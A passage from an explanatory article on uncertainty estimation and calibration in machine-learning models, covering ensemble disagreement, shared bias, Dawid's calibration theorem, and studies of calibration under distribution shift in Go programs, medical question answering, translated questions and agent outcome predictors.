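$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x, \theta])}_{\text{disagreement between models}}.$$

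Here $\theta$ stands for one candidate model. The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic estimate.

Suppose three networks predict that a taxi trip will take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, each with a noise variance of 4. The average noise variance is 4, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the three predictions, $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 \approx 2.7$, so the total variance is about 6.7. If all three had predicted 12 minutes, the epistemic estimate would have been zero.

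### Why a shared error is invisible

Let $f$ be the true average length of such a trip. The prediction of network $i$ is then

$$\hat f_i = f + b + r_i,$$

where $b$ is the error that all the networks share and $r_i$ is the network's own deviation, which averages zero across networks. The argument has two premises. The epistemic estimate is the variance of $\hat f_i$ across the networks, and adding the same number to every prediction does not change that variance. It follows that

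$$\mathrm{Var}_i(f + b + r_i) = \mathrm{Var}_i(r_i),$$

so the estimate is the same whatever the value of $b$. If the true average is 12 minutes, the networks that predicted 10, 12 and 14 are right on average. If it is 20, they are 8 minutes too low on average. The epistemic estimate is 2.7 in both cases. The bathroom scale that always read 2 kg heavy had the same problem, since its readings agreed closely with one another.

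Both premises are hard to dispute. In practice, the networks are likely to share much of their error because they usually have the same design, training data and training procedure. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two causes of shared error. The first is a model class that cannot represent the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The second is regularisation, which developers use to stop a model from fitting every accident of a limited dataset. Large neural networks can in principle represent almost any function, but regularisation pulls their predictions away from the truth in a consistent direction. It also makes the networks more alike, so it can lower the estimate of epistemic uncertainty while increasing the error that the estimate omits.

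Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) directly measured an error shared across an ensemble of networks in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*. They trained networks to replace a slow calculation in particle physics, using about 777,000 training examples with no noise in the answers. Small networks, with one layer of 32 units, overestimated the answer on about 55% of test points and were far too high on the largest values. Neither averaging the ensemble nor training for ten times as long reduced this bias. Networks with three layers of 128 units reduced the bias on large values by up to a factor of 100, but a little remained where training examples were sparse.

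In an experiment with ensembles of up to 128 networks, the average error first fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it should when $N$ independent errors cancel, and then levelled off at about 0.005%. That is small enough for many purposes, but adding more networks would not lower it.

### How bias becomes noise

The bias can still affect the other term of the formula. A network learns its noise output from its residuals, the differences between its predictions and the outcomes in its training data. Let the outcome be $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2(x)$. For a fixed prediction $\hat f(x)$, the mean squared residual splits into squared bias and variance, as the bathroom scales' error did:

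$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2 + \sigma^2(x).$$

During training, the network adjusts its noise variance $s$ to minimise the average of

$$\frac{(y - \hat f(x))^2}{2s} + \frac{\log s}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $s$ is zero when $s$ equals the mean squared residual, so the noise variance that the network learns is the true noise variance plus the squared bias.

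If the true average trip takes 20 minutes, the noise variance is 4 and every network predicts 12 minutes, each network learns a noise variance of $8^2 + 4 = 68$. The ensemble then predicts 12 minutes with a standard deviation of about 8, all of it classed as traffic noise. For a single trip, that standard deviation is a fair guide to the size of the error. But a company planning 100 such trips would expect the random errors to cancel and leave the average within about 0.8 minutes of the prediction, when it would actually be about 8 minutes off. Classing the error as noise also misleads anyone who uses epistemic uncertainty to decide where to collect more data, because it implies that more data on these trips wouldn't help.

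This derivation assumes that the training outcomes reveal the bias. They may not.

| Where the shared error occurs | Learned noise | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for inputs with plenty of accurate training outcomes | True noise plus squared bias | Does not show it |
| The training outcomes themselves, all shifted by the same amount | True noise only | Does not show it |
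| Predictions for inputs with no training outcomes nearby | An extrapolation from other inputs | May rise, but does not measure the shared part |

If a faulty clock had recorded every trip as 3 minutes shorter than it was, networks that learned those times perfectly would have no residuals beyond ordinary noise. Bahl and colleagues acknowledge that no uncertainty estimate of this kind can detect such a shift without outside calibration, further assumptions or knowledge of the subject.

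Disagreement between networks is more informative on inputs far from the training data, because the data do less to constrain their predictions there. When Bahl and colleagues removed a region from their training data, the uncertainty estimates of both ensembles and Bayesian networks revealed the gap. A rise in disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) show that uncertainty estimates can still be too low away from the data. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to whole curves, to points from the two ends of an interval. In the middle, the true curve ran outside the uncertainty band. When they added five points, the fitted uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere, even though the earlier band had been too narrow.

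### A test with a known answer

Real datasets rarely reveal the true noise or the true average, so Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a formula:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, x^4).$$

The inputs $x$ lie between 0 and 1 and follow a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, so most are near 1. The curve swings up and down more than seven times below $x = 0.4$, where there is almost no noise. Above 0.4 it declines smoothly, while the standard deviation of the noise, $x^2$, rises towards 1. A good method should report high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

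The experiment used deep ensembles of networks with four hidden layers of 100 units, trained on datasets of 50, 100 and 500 points. On the left, the predictions missed the true curve by a wide margin, yet the estimated epistemic uncertainty there was low, and the estimated noise was high where there was almost none. The derivation predicts this result for a shared bias.

They also measured how much the predictions vary when both the data and the random start change, by drawing 20 fresh datasets from the formula and training ten networks on each. The members of a deep ensemble all see the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects the random starts but not the variation between datasets. The table gives averages over the test points, with the published variances converted to standard deviations.

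| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Disagreement within the deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Variation across datasets and random starts | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Difference between predicted and true noise | 0.235 | 0.122 |

The disagreement among the ensemble's members was smaller than the ensemble's bias. It was also well below the full random variation, so it understated even the part of the error that such methods are supposed to measure.

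Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias to regularisation. Scarce data must also have contributed, since only about 18% of the inputs fall to the left of 0.4. With 100 training points, the networks had to learn seven swings from about 18 examples. Jiménez and colleagues also warn that more data can make networks more confident without making them more accurate, particularly where the curve is hard to learn. On average, however, the bias fell by about a third as the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, slightly more than the disagreement did.

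Their test on real data gives weaker support. They trained networks to predict the length of New York taxi trips, using 1% of a dataset of 1.2 million trips. The deep ensemble again understated the random variation, with an average variance of 0.0083 against 0.0129 for networks trained on 100 different subsets. But its average noise estimate differed from the reference value by only 0.0004, or about 0.3%. The difference was larger where the predictions were more biased. The reference value came from five networks trained on the full dataset, and any bias those networks share would inflate that value too.

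Jiménez and colleagues conclude from the theory and these experiments that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is "fundamentally unattainable", because the methods have no access to the true distribution. They recommend treating the estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. Their own results show that this is not always safe, because high disagreement can simply mean that the networks have fitted the data badly. With 100 training points, two of the Bayesian approximations had average disagreement variances of 2.1 and 4.2, although the true curve never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The one at 4.2 had less bias than the deep ensemble, whose variance was 0.007.

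### Attempts to include the bias

The argument about shared errors applies to a fixed set of candidate models, so one response is to widen the set. In an example from Bahl and colleagues, only one straight line passes through two data points, so someone who considers only straight lines has no epistemic uncertainty. Infinitely many parabolas pass through the same points, so someone who allows parabolas has unlimited uncertainty away from those points. If the truth is curved, widening the set makes the candidate models disagree where the straight line would have been wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

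But the two points are not enough to determine whether to allow parabolas. That choice requires more data or outside knowledge, such as a physical law. A richer model can also correct its bias only where it has outcomes to learn from, which is why some bias remained in the large physics networks where examples were sparse. With a flexible network, training may find only a small set of similar candidates among all those the network could represent.

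Another approach is to include the bias in the model explicitly. Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning*, combined three existing models of air pollution in eastern Massachusetts. Their prediction is

$$y = \sum_k w_k f_k(x) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k$ are the existing models, $w_k$ are their weights and $\delta(x)$ is a correction for the bias that they share. Before seeing any outcomes, the method treats $\delta$ as zero on average, with a spread that depends on assumptions about how large and how smooth the bias is. Where pollution measurements are dense, $\delta$ moves towards the observed bias and its uncertainty shrinks. Far from any measurement it returns to zero, with a wide uncertainty.

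This is an improvement because the method can report that an unknown bias may exist. But in a domain without observed outcomes, the reported size of the bias comes from the modeller's initial assumption, and the correction is zero whatever the true bias is. A modeller who assumed a small bias would get a small uncertainty back. Liu and colleagues defend the zero correction by arguing that experts presumably designed the existing models for the problem. That judgement comes from outside the method, and it may not hold for a language model asked about a subject that its developers never considered.

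Lahlou and colleagues estimate the error itself instead of the disagreement. Their method, DEUP, trains a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be. It has four steps:

1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Apply it to inputs that it did not see in training and whose outcomes are known, and record its squared errors.
3. Train a second model to predict the squared error from the input.
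4. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

By the same algebra as before, the expected squared error is the noise plus $(f(x) - \hat f(x))^2$. Subtracting the noise leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, including any shared bias. In the taxi example, the second model would learn an error of 68. If the noise is known to be 4, the remaining 64 is epistemic uncertainty, while the deep ensemble's estimate of it was zero.

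DEUP therefore needs two pieces of information that the ensemble does not have. The first is outcomes the main model has not seen, since a model's errors on its own training data usually understate its errors on new data. The second is a separate estimate of the noise, which Lahlou and colleagues suggest getting in a laboratory by measuring the same sample several times. The spread of those measurements doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so the model's bias cannot inflate it. If repeated outcomes are unavailable, they treat the whole error as epistemic, which overstates the lack of knowledge wherever the outcomes are noisy.

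Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then shown photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.43 for DEUP and 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods distinguished familiar from unfamiliar photographs equally well, with an AUROC of 0.933. The gain in correlation was modest, but DEUP had no house numbers to learn from. The researchers trained its second model on the errors the main model made when tested on some of the ten classes that they had withheld from its training.

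No training procedure can settle whether errors on withheld vehicles are a good guide to errors on house numbers, because that depends on facts about the world. The same limit applies to a second model that learned from checked answers on German and French law and then estimated the error on Colombian law, and that model could have a bias of its own. DEUP's usual estimate also gives only the size of an error, because squaring removes the sign. A user may learn that a prediction is off by about 8 minutes without learning whether it is too high or too low.

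Jiménez and colleagues accept that methods of this kind are robust to the main model's bias, so their phrase "fundamentally unattainable" is best read as a claim about estimates that rely only on the spread of the candidate models. A tester can use checked outcomes from the domain to measure the bias, at least as an average over groups of inputs.

### What a forecaster can believe about its own calibration

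Bayesian theory limits how far a model can assess its own reliability. In 1982, Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

A coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but is sure to lose money on. Dawid imagines her forecasting the weather each day for the next. She has one fixed probability distribution over everything that might happen, and calculates each forecast from it, given all she has seen so far, including the outcomes of her earlier forecasts. A tester then selects some of the days. The tester may use any information available when she made each forecast, but not the outcome. Among the selected days up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the share on which it rained and $\pi_k$ her average forecast.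 If the selection continues for ever, then according to her own distribution

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Given what she knows the day before, a forecaster expects the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. Under her own probabilities, the average of these differences over $n$ selected days has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000.

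The tester can check ordinary calibration by selecting all the days with a forecast near 30%, but can also select days after rain or questions on Colombian law. A coherent forecaster who learns every outcome must therefore be certain that she has no lasting calibration gap in any domain that someone can identify in advance.

A forecaster's assumptions can make her certain of something false. In an example based on one of Dawid's, a forecaster assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, regardless of the day before. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, her forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose that it actually rains on 30% of days overall, but on 60% of days that follow rain and about 17% of days that follow a dry day. Her forecast settles at 30%, so she is well calibrated overall, but on days after rain her forecast is 30 points too low. She is nevertheless certain that no such gap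 can persist, because her assumptions rule out the pattern that causes it.

Evidence cannot change the forecaster's mind either, unless her original distribution allowed for the pattern. Suppose she states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the next 100 temperatures are higher. Under her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion, but she must still attribute the result to luck. Dawid concludes that it would be incoherent for her to adjust her next forecast because of her poor record, since her forecasts were supposed to already account for that record.

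Dawid considered this a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is so confident. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting scheme fails in some possible world. In his construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 30%, it rains on 80% of days, and when the forecast is 80%, it rains on 20%.

Schervish showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many possible sequences of outcomes. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot strengthens this result by proving that calibration is rare in a topological sense. Bayesian forecasters are nevertheless certain that they will be calibrated, and Belot argues that this raises doubts about how closely Bayesianism is connected to rationality.

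His result doesn't mean that forecasters usually fail in practice, because an outcome that is "typical" in the topological sense can be improbable. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which it does so are topologically rare. The criticism does establish that the forecaster's certainty comes from her own distribution, so someone who doubts that distribution has no reason to share her certainty.

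### Bias in a known and in an unknown direction

A coherent forecaster expects no bias in her estimates once she has corrected for any bias she can predict. This is less strange when she knows the direction of the bias. If she believes that her estimates of trip times are 3 minutes too low on average, she should add 3 minutes. If she is about to state 90% confidence but expects to be right on only 60% of such questions, her probability is really 60%.

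When the direction of a bias is unknown, no correction would help on average, but a person can still report a wider uncertainty. Suppose the owner of a bathroom scale knows from the manual that such scales are typically off by 2 kg, in either direction. She should report an uncertainty of about 2 kg, however many readings she averages.

Suppose a forecaster has to answer 100 questions on an unfamiliar subject. She thinks she is equally likely to get 90% or 50% of them right, and has no reason to be more confident in one answer than another. If nobody tells her the correct answers as she goes, she should state 70% confidence in each of hers. But she should expect to get about 90 or about 50 right, and would be surprised to get 70. She therefore expects to be miscalibrated by about 20 points on this subject, but doesn't know whether she will be overconfident or underconfident.

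This is consistent with Dawid's theorem, which requires that she learn the outcomes. If she learned that nine of her first ten answers were right, her next forecast would rise to 89%, and her calibration would improve as she continued. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives the general rule that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. Dawid cites a related argument by Harrison that one person's estimates of seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, are related because the same person made them. Someone who doubts her own calibration should therefore not treat her errors as independent.

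Language models need not be coherent in this sense. A model's word probabilities form a distribution over texts, but they measure which words are likely to follow, not whether a claim about Colombian procedure is true. A stated confidence of 90% is itself part of the text, and nothing guarantees that the figures a model gives for a claim and its negation will add up to 100%, or that either will stay the same when the user rewords the question. A deployed model with fixed weights also gets no feedback on whether its earlier answers were right unless someone supplies the outcomes.

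A model can correctly say that it is often overconfident about foreign law and still give 90% confidence to its next answer on the subject, without adjusting for that tendency. Asking a model whether it is biased in a domain is therefore no substitute for checking its answers there.

The user can also adjust the model's confidence to fit its record. Dawid's forecaster would be incoherent if she revised her own sequential forecasts this way, but Dawid mentions the common suggestion that someone who relies on another person's forecasts should do so. If the lawyer in Bogotá has checked 100 answers that the model gave with 80% confidence and found 44 of them right, she can read its next "80%" on Colombian law as about 44%. She isn't contradicting herself, because the model's figure didn't take her checks into account.

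## Calibration when the inputs change

The lawyer in Bogotá can read the model's "80%" as about 44% only while her new questions resemble the 100 she checked. Every calibration result has this limit, because calibration is an average over a particular distribution of inputs and right answers. An unchanged model can lose its calibration if people start asking it different questions, or if the right answers to the old questions change.

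### Three kinds of change

The simplest change is in the mix of inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the example of 900 general questions and 100 on Colombian law, the model was perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence. If a legal service in Bogotá adopts it and asks only about Colombian law, it will be right 44% of the time at the same 80%. When a share $w$ of the questions is legal, the calibration gap is

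$$0.80 - (0.84 - 0.40w) = 0.40w - 0.04.$$

The gap is −4 points with no legal questions, +16 when half are legal and +36 when all are. It is zero only at $w = 0.1$, the share of legal questions in the original test.

Grouping loss makes a model vulnerable to this kind of change. A model that gave 84% confidence on general questions and 44% on legal ones would stay calibrated whatever the proportion of legal questions. It could still become miscalibrated if the mix of questions within Colombian law changed, for example from civil procedure to tax.

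The right answers can also change while the questions stay the same. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of legal questions correctly, at 80% confidence, and then a reform changes the answers to 30% of the questions. If the model was equally accurate on the affected and unaffected questions, and none of its old mistakes match the new law, its accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$. Users see the same answers with the same confidence as before, but the model is now overconfident by 24 points.

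Finally, the inputs may be unlike anything in the training data or the calibration test. The model then has to extrapolate, and earlier results are no guide to how closely its confidence will match its accuracy.

These cases overlap. If the date counts as part of the question, a question asked after the reform is unlike the training data. A new set of examination questions may differ from the old one in subject, difficulty and format at once. The distinction still matters because old test results can sometimes be adjusted for a new mix of questions, but not for a change in the law.

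### A Go program that was certain it would win

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for positions misjudged by KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the program's chance of winning, and KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. Each step of this search is a "visit", and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much better than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

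Researchers trained a program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it, but loses to amateur players. An earlier attack had made KataGo pass too soon, so most of the tests used a copy with a fixed rule against that. The ring strategy, which the researchers call "cyclic", won 95.7% of 1,052 games against this copy at 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% without the rule, so the rule did not cause the losses. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the strategy still won 72% of 50 games.

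For most of each game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits it won only 4.3% of these games, so its earlier confidence was about 95 percentage points too high.

KataGo learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, and a calibration test on such games would have revealed little of the problem. Many players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness. But an opponent who knows about a rare kind of position can create it in every game. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Most people who question a model aren't looking for its weaknesses, so the case is better evidence of how large a hidden error can be than of how often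 users will encounter one.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) follows the results up to May 2024.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Original | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
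| May 2023, retrained | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, retrained | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, retrained | Trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

The retrained program could beat the original attacker, even with very little search. Attackers with more training then beat it again with rings of slightly different shapes. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over reliably to the rest. The training did make KataGo harder to beat, since no later attacker matched the original win rate at comparable levels of search.

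Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play, which gives a program only one kind of opponent to learn from.

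The retraining shows that a test on known failures can be too reassuring about calibration. The May 2023 network would have done well against the original attacker, but that result would have been little help in predicting how it would do against the next attacker.

### Medical questions at two levels of difficulty

A more ordinary change is from standard exam questions to specialist ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that look up medical documents only when a language model seems unsure of its answer. These systems work only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and 500 questions from each of three sets. Confidence was the margin between the probabilities of the model's top two options.

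| Questions | Options | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 4 | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| Broader medical and biological | 3–10 | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| Specialist | 10 | 14.8% | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, the margin was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Documents would have raised accuracy most on these questions, by 11.2 points, but the system could not identify which ones needed them, so its best policy was to look up documents every time.

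She and her colleagues call this a failure of calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. They report no calibration gap for any of the three sets, so their results don't show how overconfident the model was.

Low accuracy explains part of the fall in AUROC. A model that could reliably answer 5.3% of the questions and guessed the rest at random from ten options would score 14.8%. About 47 of its 74 right answers would be lucky guesses, which no confidence signal could separate from the unlucky ones. Even if its confidence perfectly separated guesses from reliable answers, its AUROC would be only about 0.68. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 0.94 on the licensing questions. The real model's AUROC was about two-thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling on the licensing questions, but almost none of the way on the specialist ones, so guessing doesn't fully explain the fall.

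Other ways of measuring confidence did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, She and colleagues compared five signals:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 0.394 |
| Margin between the top two options | 0.391 |
| Entropy (how widely the probability is spread) | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.522 |
| Confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.391 |

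They read the values below 0.5 as a sign that high confidence was associated with wrong answers. The evidence for this is thin. Only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so an AUROC at chance level would have a standard error of about 0.06, and 0.39 is just under two standard errors below 0.5. The paper's figures for the margin on specialist questions range from 0.391 to 0.506.

They also tried to repair the margin. They reversed its ranking, stretched it, gave more weight to questions that resembled the licensing questions, and combined these methods. The best AUROC was 0.507, a gain of 0.001. Stretching could not raise the AUROC because it doesn't change the ranking. (The paper's count of five corrections appears to include the uncorrected margin.)

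Five newer models, tested on 200 questions from each set with the confidence they stated, give a more mixed picture.

| Model | Licensing: accuracy / AUROC | Broader: accuracy / AUROC | Specialist: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% / 0.869 | 93.5% / 0.649 | 57.5% / 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% / 0.842 | 93.0% / 0.627 | 45.0% / 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% / 0.815 | 88.0% / 0.674 | 31.0% / 0.532 |
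| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% / 0.542 | 90.0% / 0.485 | 41.0% / 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% / 0.461 | 92.0% / 0.529 | 30.5% / 0.493 |

Question difficulty only partly explains these results. It can't explain those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, which were near chance on the licensing questions too. The other three models were about as accurate on the broader medical questions as on the licensing ones, yet most of the fall for Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.1, and about half of it for MiniMax-M2.5, had already happened on the broader set. The figures for the easier sets are also imprecise because they depend on how a model ranks a handful of mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, got only eight licensing questions wrong.

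### The same questions in other languages

Translation is a cleaner test because it changes the form of a question but not its answer. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and on versions translated by people into 14 other languages. LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages.

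Outside English, LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident. There were exceptions such as Chinese, where its ECE (41.9%) was higher than its accuracy (23.1%), which underconfidence alone cannot produce. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. So a user who knows only that a domain is unfamiliar to a model can't reliably tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

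How much calibration changes under translation depends on the model. Qwen3's ECE rose only from 12.1% in English to 13.7% in other languages, and Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English (27.2% against 28.7%). Zhou and colleagues link the differences to training data. Qwen3, whose data covered 119 languages, had a gap of 1.6 points between English and the rest, compared with 5.5 points for the older Qwen2.5, whose data covered 29. However, all eight models were worse at ranking their answers outside English. Qwen3's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73, even though its ECE barely changed.

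### A forecaster that meets a new agent

A forecaster's input can also be another AI system's behaviour. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that monitors an AI agent working on a programming task and ends the run once it predicts success or failure with at least 95% confidence. Cao tested the predictor on each of ten agents after training it on the other nine, using 500 tasks.

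Across all ten agents, the predictor forecast success 2,465 times with an average confidence of 96.6%, and was right 94.6% of the time, a gap of 2 points. Most of that gap comes from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. When it was the new agent, only 78.3% of the 235 forecasts of success were right, a gap of 18.6 points. It accounts for 51 of the 132 wrong forecasts of success. For the other nine agents together, the gap is about 0.2 points.

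Cao then asked whether the predictor transfers badly to new agents in general, and found little sign of it. The same predictor's gaps on two new agents typically differed by less than 4 points. Only two errors persisted through all the checks, the one on successes by gpt-5-mini and one of about 11 points on failures by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither clearly recurred on a second benchmark, where the predictor was never confident enough to forecast a success for gpt-5-mini. The errors may therefore depend on the tasks as well as the agent. Such a predictor will probably work on an eleventh agent, but a user can't tell from its 95% confidence whether that agent is another exception.

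### Calibration that partly carries over

Researchers have long known that confidence can become unreliable away from the training data, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, cite Ovadia and colleagues (2019) for the point. Their own results show that the loss need not be complete. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for stating accurate confidence both before and after its reasoning. The first figure had to match the share of its attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second had to match whether the answer it had just given was right. They then tested the later figure on three sets of questions outside mathematics. The results for the smaller of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, were:

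| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 38.2% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.0% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5.0% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |

The training reduced calibration error on every new task by more than half, though the error remained about three to eleven times as large as on mathematics. On GPQA, the model's confidence fell but became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had with a constant confidence of 38.2%.

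How much calibration carries over depends on the task. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 on mathematics and 0.025 on GPQA, so its calibration transferred almost completely there, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.399. The two-part design helped, since the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose to 0.143 when Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence figures.

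In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from a language model's internal states, using Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. One version had an average ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on five sets of factual questions. RLCR, which trains the model itself to state its confidence, had an average ECE of 0.105 on mathematics but 0.354 on the factual questions. A developer who compared the two methods only on mathematics would have seen almost no difference.

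This result is an average. The ECE was below 0.04 on two of the five factual sets but 0.143 on WebQuestions, because the network's confidence averaged 44% while 57% of its answers were right. Discrimination was also worse on the factual questions, where a second version of the network had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.896 on mathematics.

A third method learns without being given the right answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each question twice and learn to predict when the two answers will agree. When they trained the method on one language or subject and tested it on another, its average ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.175 for the model's own token probabilities. A simpler version, which only adjusts those probabilities, made calibration worse when trained on one set of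 mathematics problems and tested on another, raising ECE from 0.101 to 0.140.

These studies used open models with no more than 30 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently. They do show that calibration can survive a change of task. But the same training left one model almost perfectly calibrated on GPQA and 40 points off on SimpleQA, and the researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they had the answers to both tests.

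### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

A company that runs a model usually has many new questions but few checked answers. It can detect a change in the inputs from the questions alone, for example by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on questions it has not seen, the two sets differ. A classifier trained this way easily separated the licensing questions from the specialist ones. But it rated nearly all the specialist questions as equally unlike the licensing questions, so its ratings did not help predict which ones the model would get wrong.

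No method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy from the questions and the model's outputs alone. Imagine two worlds in which users ask the same 1,000 questions and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but 80% of the answers are right in the first world and 44% in the second. Any method that uses only the questions and outputs must give the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 80% would be 36 points too high in the second. The midpoint, 62%, has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still off by 18 points in each world.

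The situation in this thought experiment can arise whenever a law is amended. The questions may be identical before and after the reform, so a detector finds no shift even though many answers are now wrong. Conversely, any detector can distinguish English questions from their Yoruba or Korean translations, yet Qwen3's average ECE barely changed outside English. A warning that the inputs have shifted is a good reason to check some answers, but it doesn't measure the harm, and harm can occur without a warning.

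To estimate accuracy without new checked answers, someone has to assume that part of the old relationship still holds. The most useful assumption is that only the mix has changed. Suppose a new service's questions are half general and half about Colombian law. In the original test those shares were 90% and 10%, so each general answer in it now counts for $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each legal answer for $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimated accuracy is

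$$\frac{0.56 \times 756 + 5 \times 44}{1000} \approx 64\%,$$

which is correct if the new legal questions are like the old ones. If they are harder, the estimate is too high, and the new questions alone cannot prove that they are. The method also has nothing to work with when the old test contained no similar inputs. No weighting of KataGo's games against itself could have estimated its results in ring positions if those games had contained none.

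Another common assumption is that only the overall success rate has changed. A forecaster can then multiply the odds of success by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If 70% of runs succeeded in training and 50% succeed with a new agent, a forecast of 95% becomes 89%. Cao applied this correction to gpt-5-mini, using its actual success rate, which nobody would know in advance. The gap shrank only from 18.6 to 14.2 points, so most of the error came from something else.

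The method of Zollo and colleagues relies on the assumption that an answer the model would repeat is likely to be right. Let $s$ be the probability that the model would give the same answer again, and $y$ be 1 if the answer is right. For answers with confidence $v$, they show that

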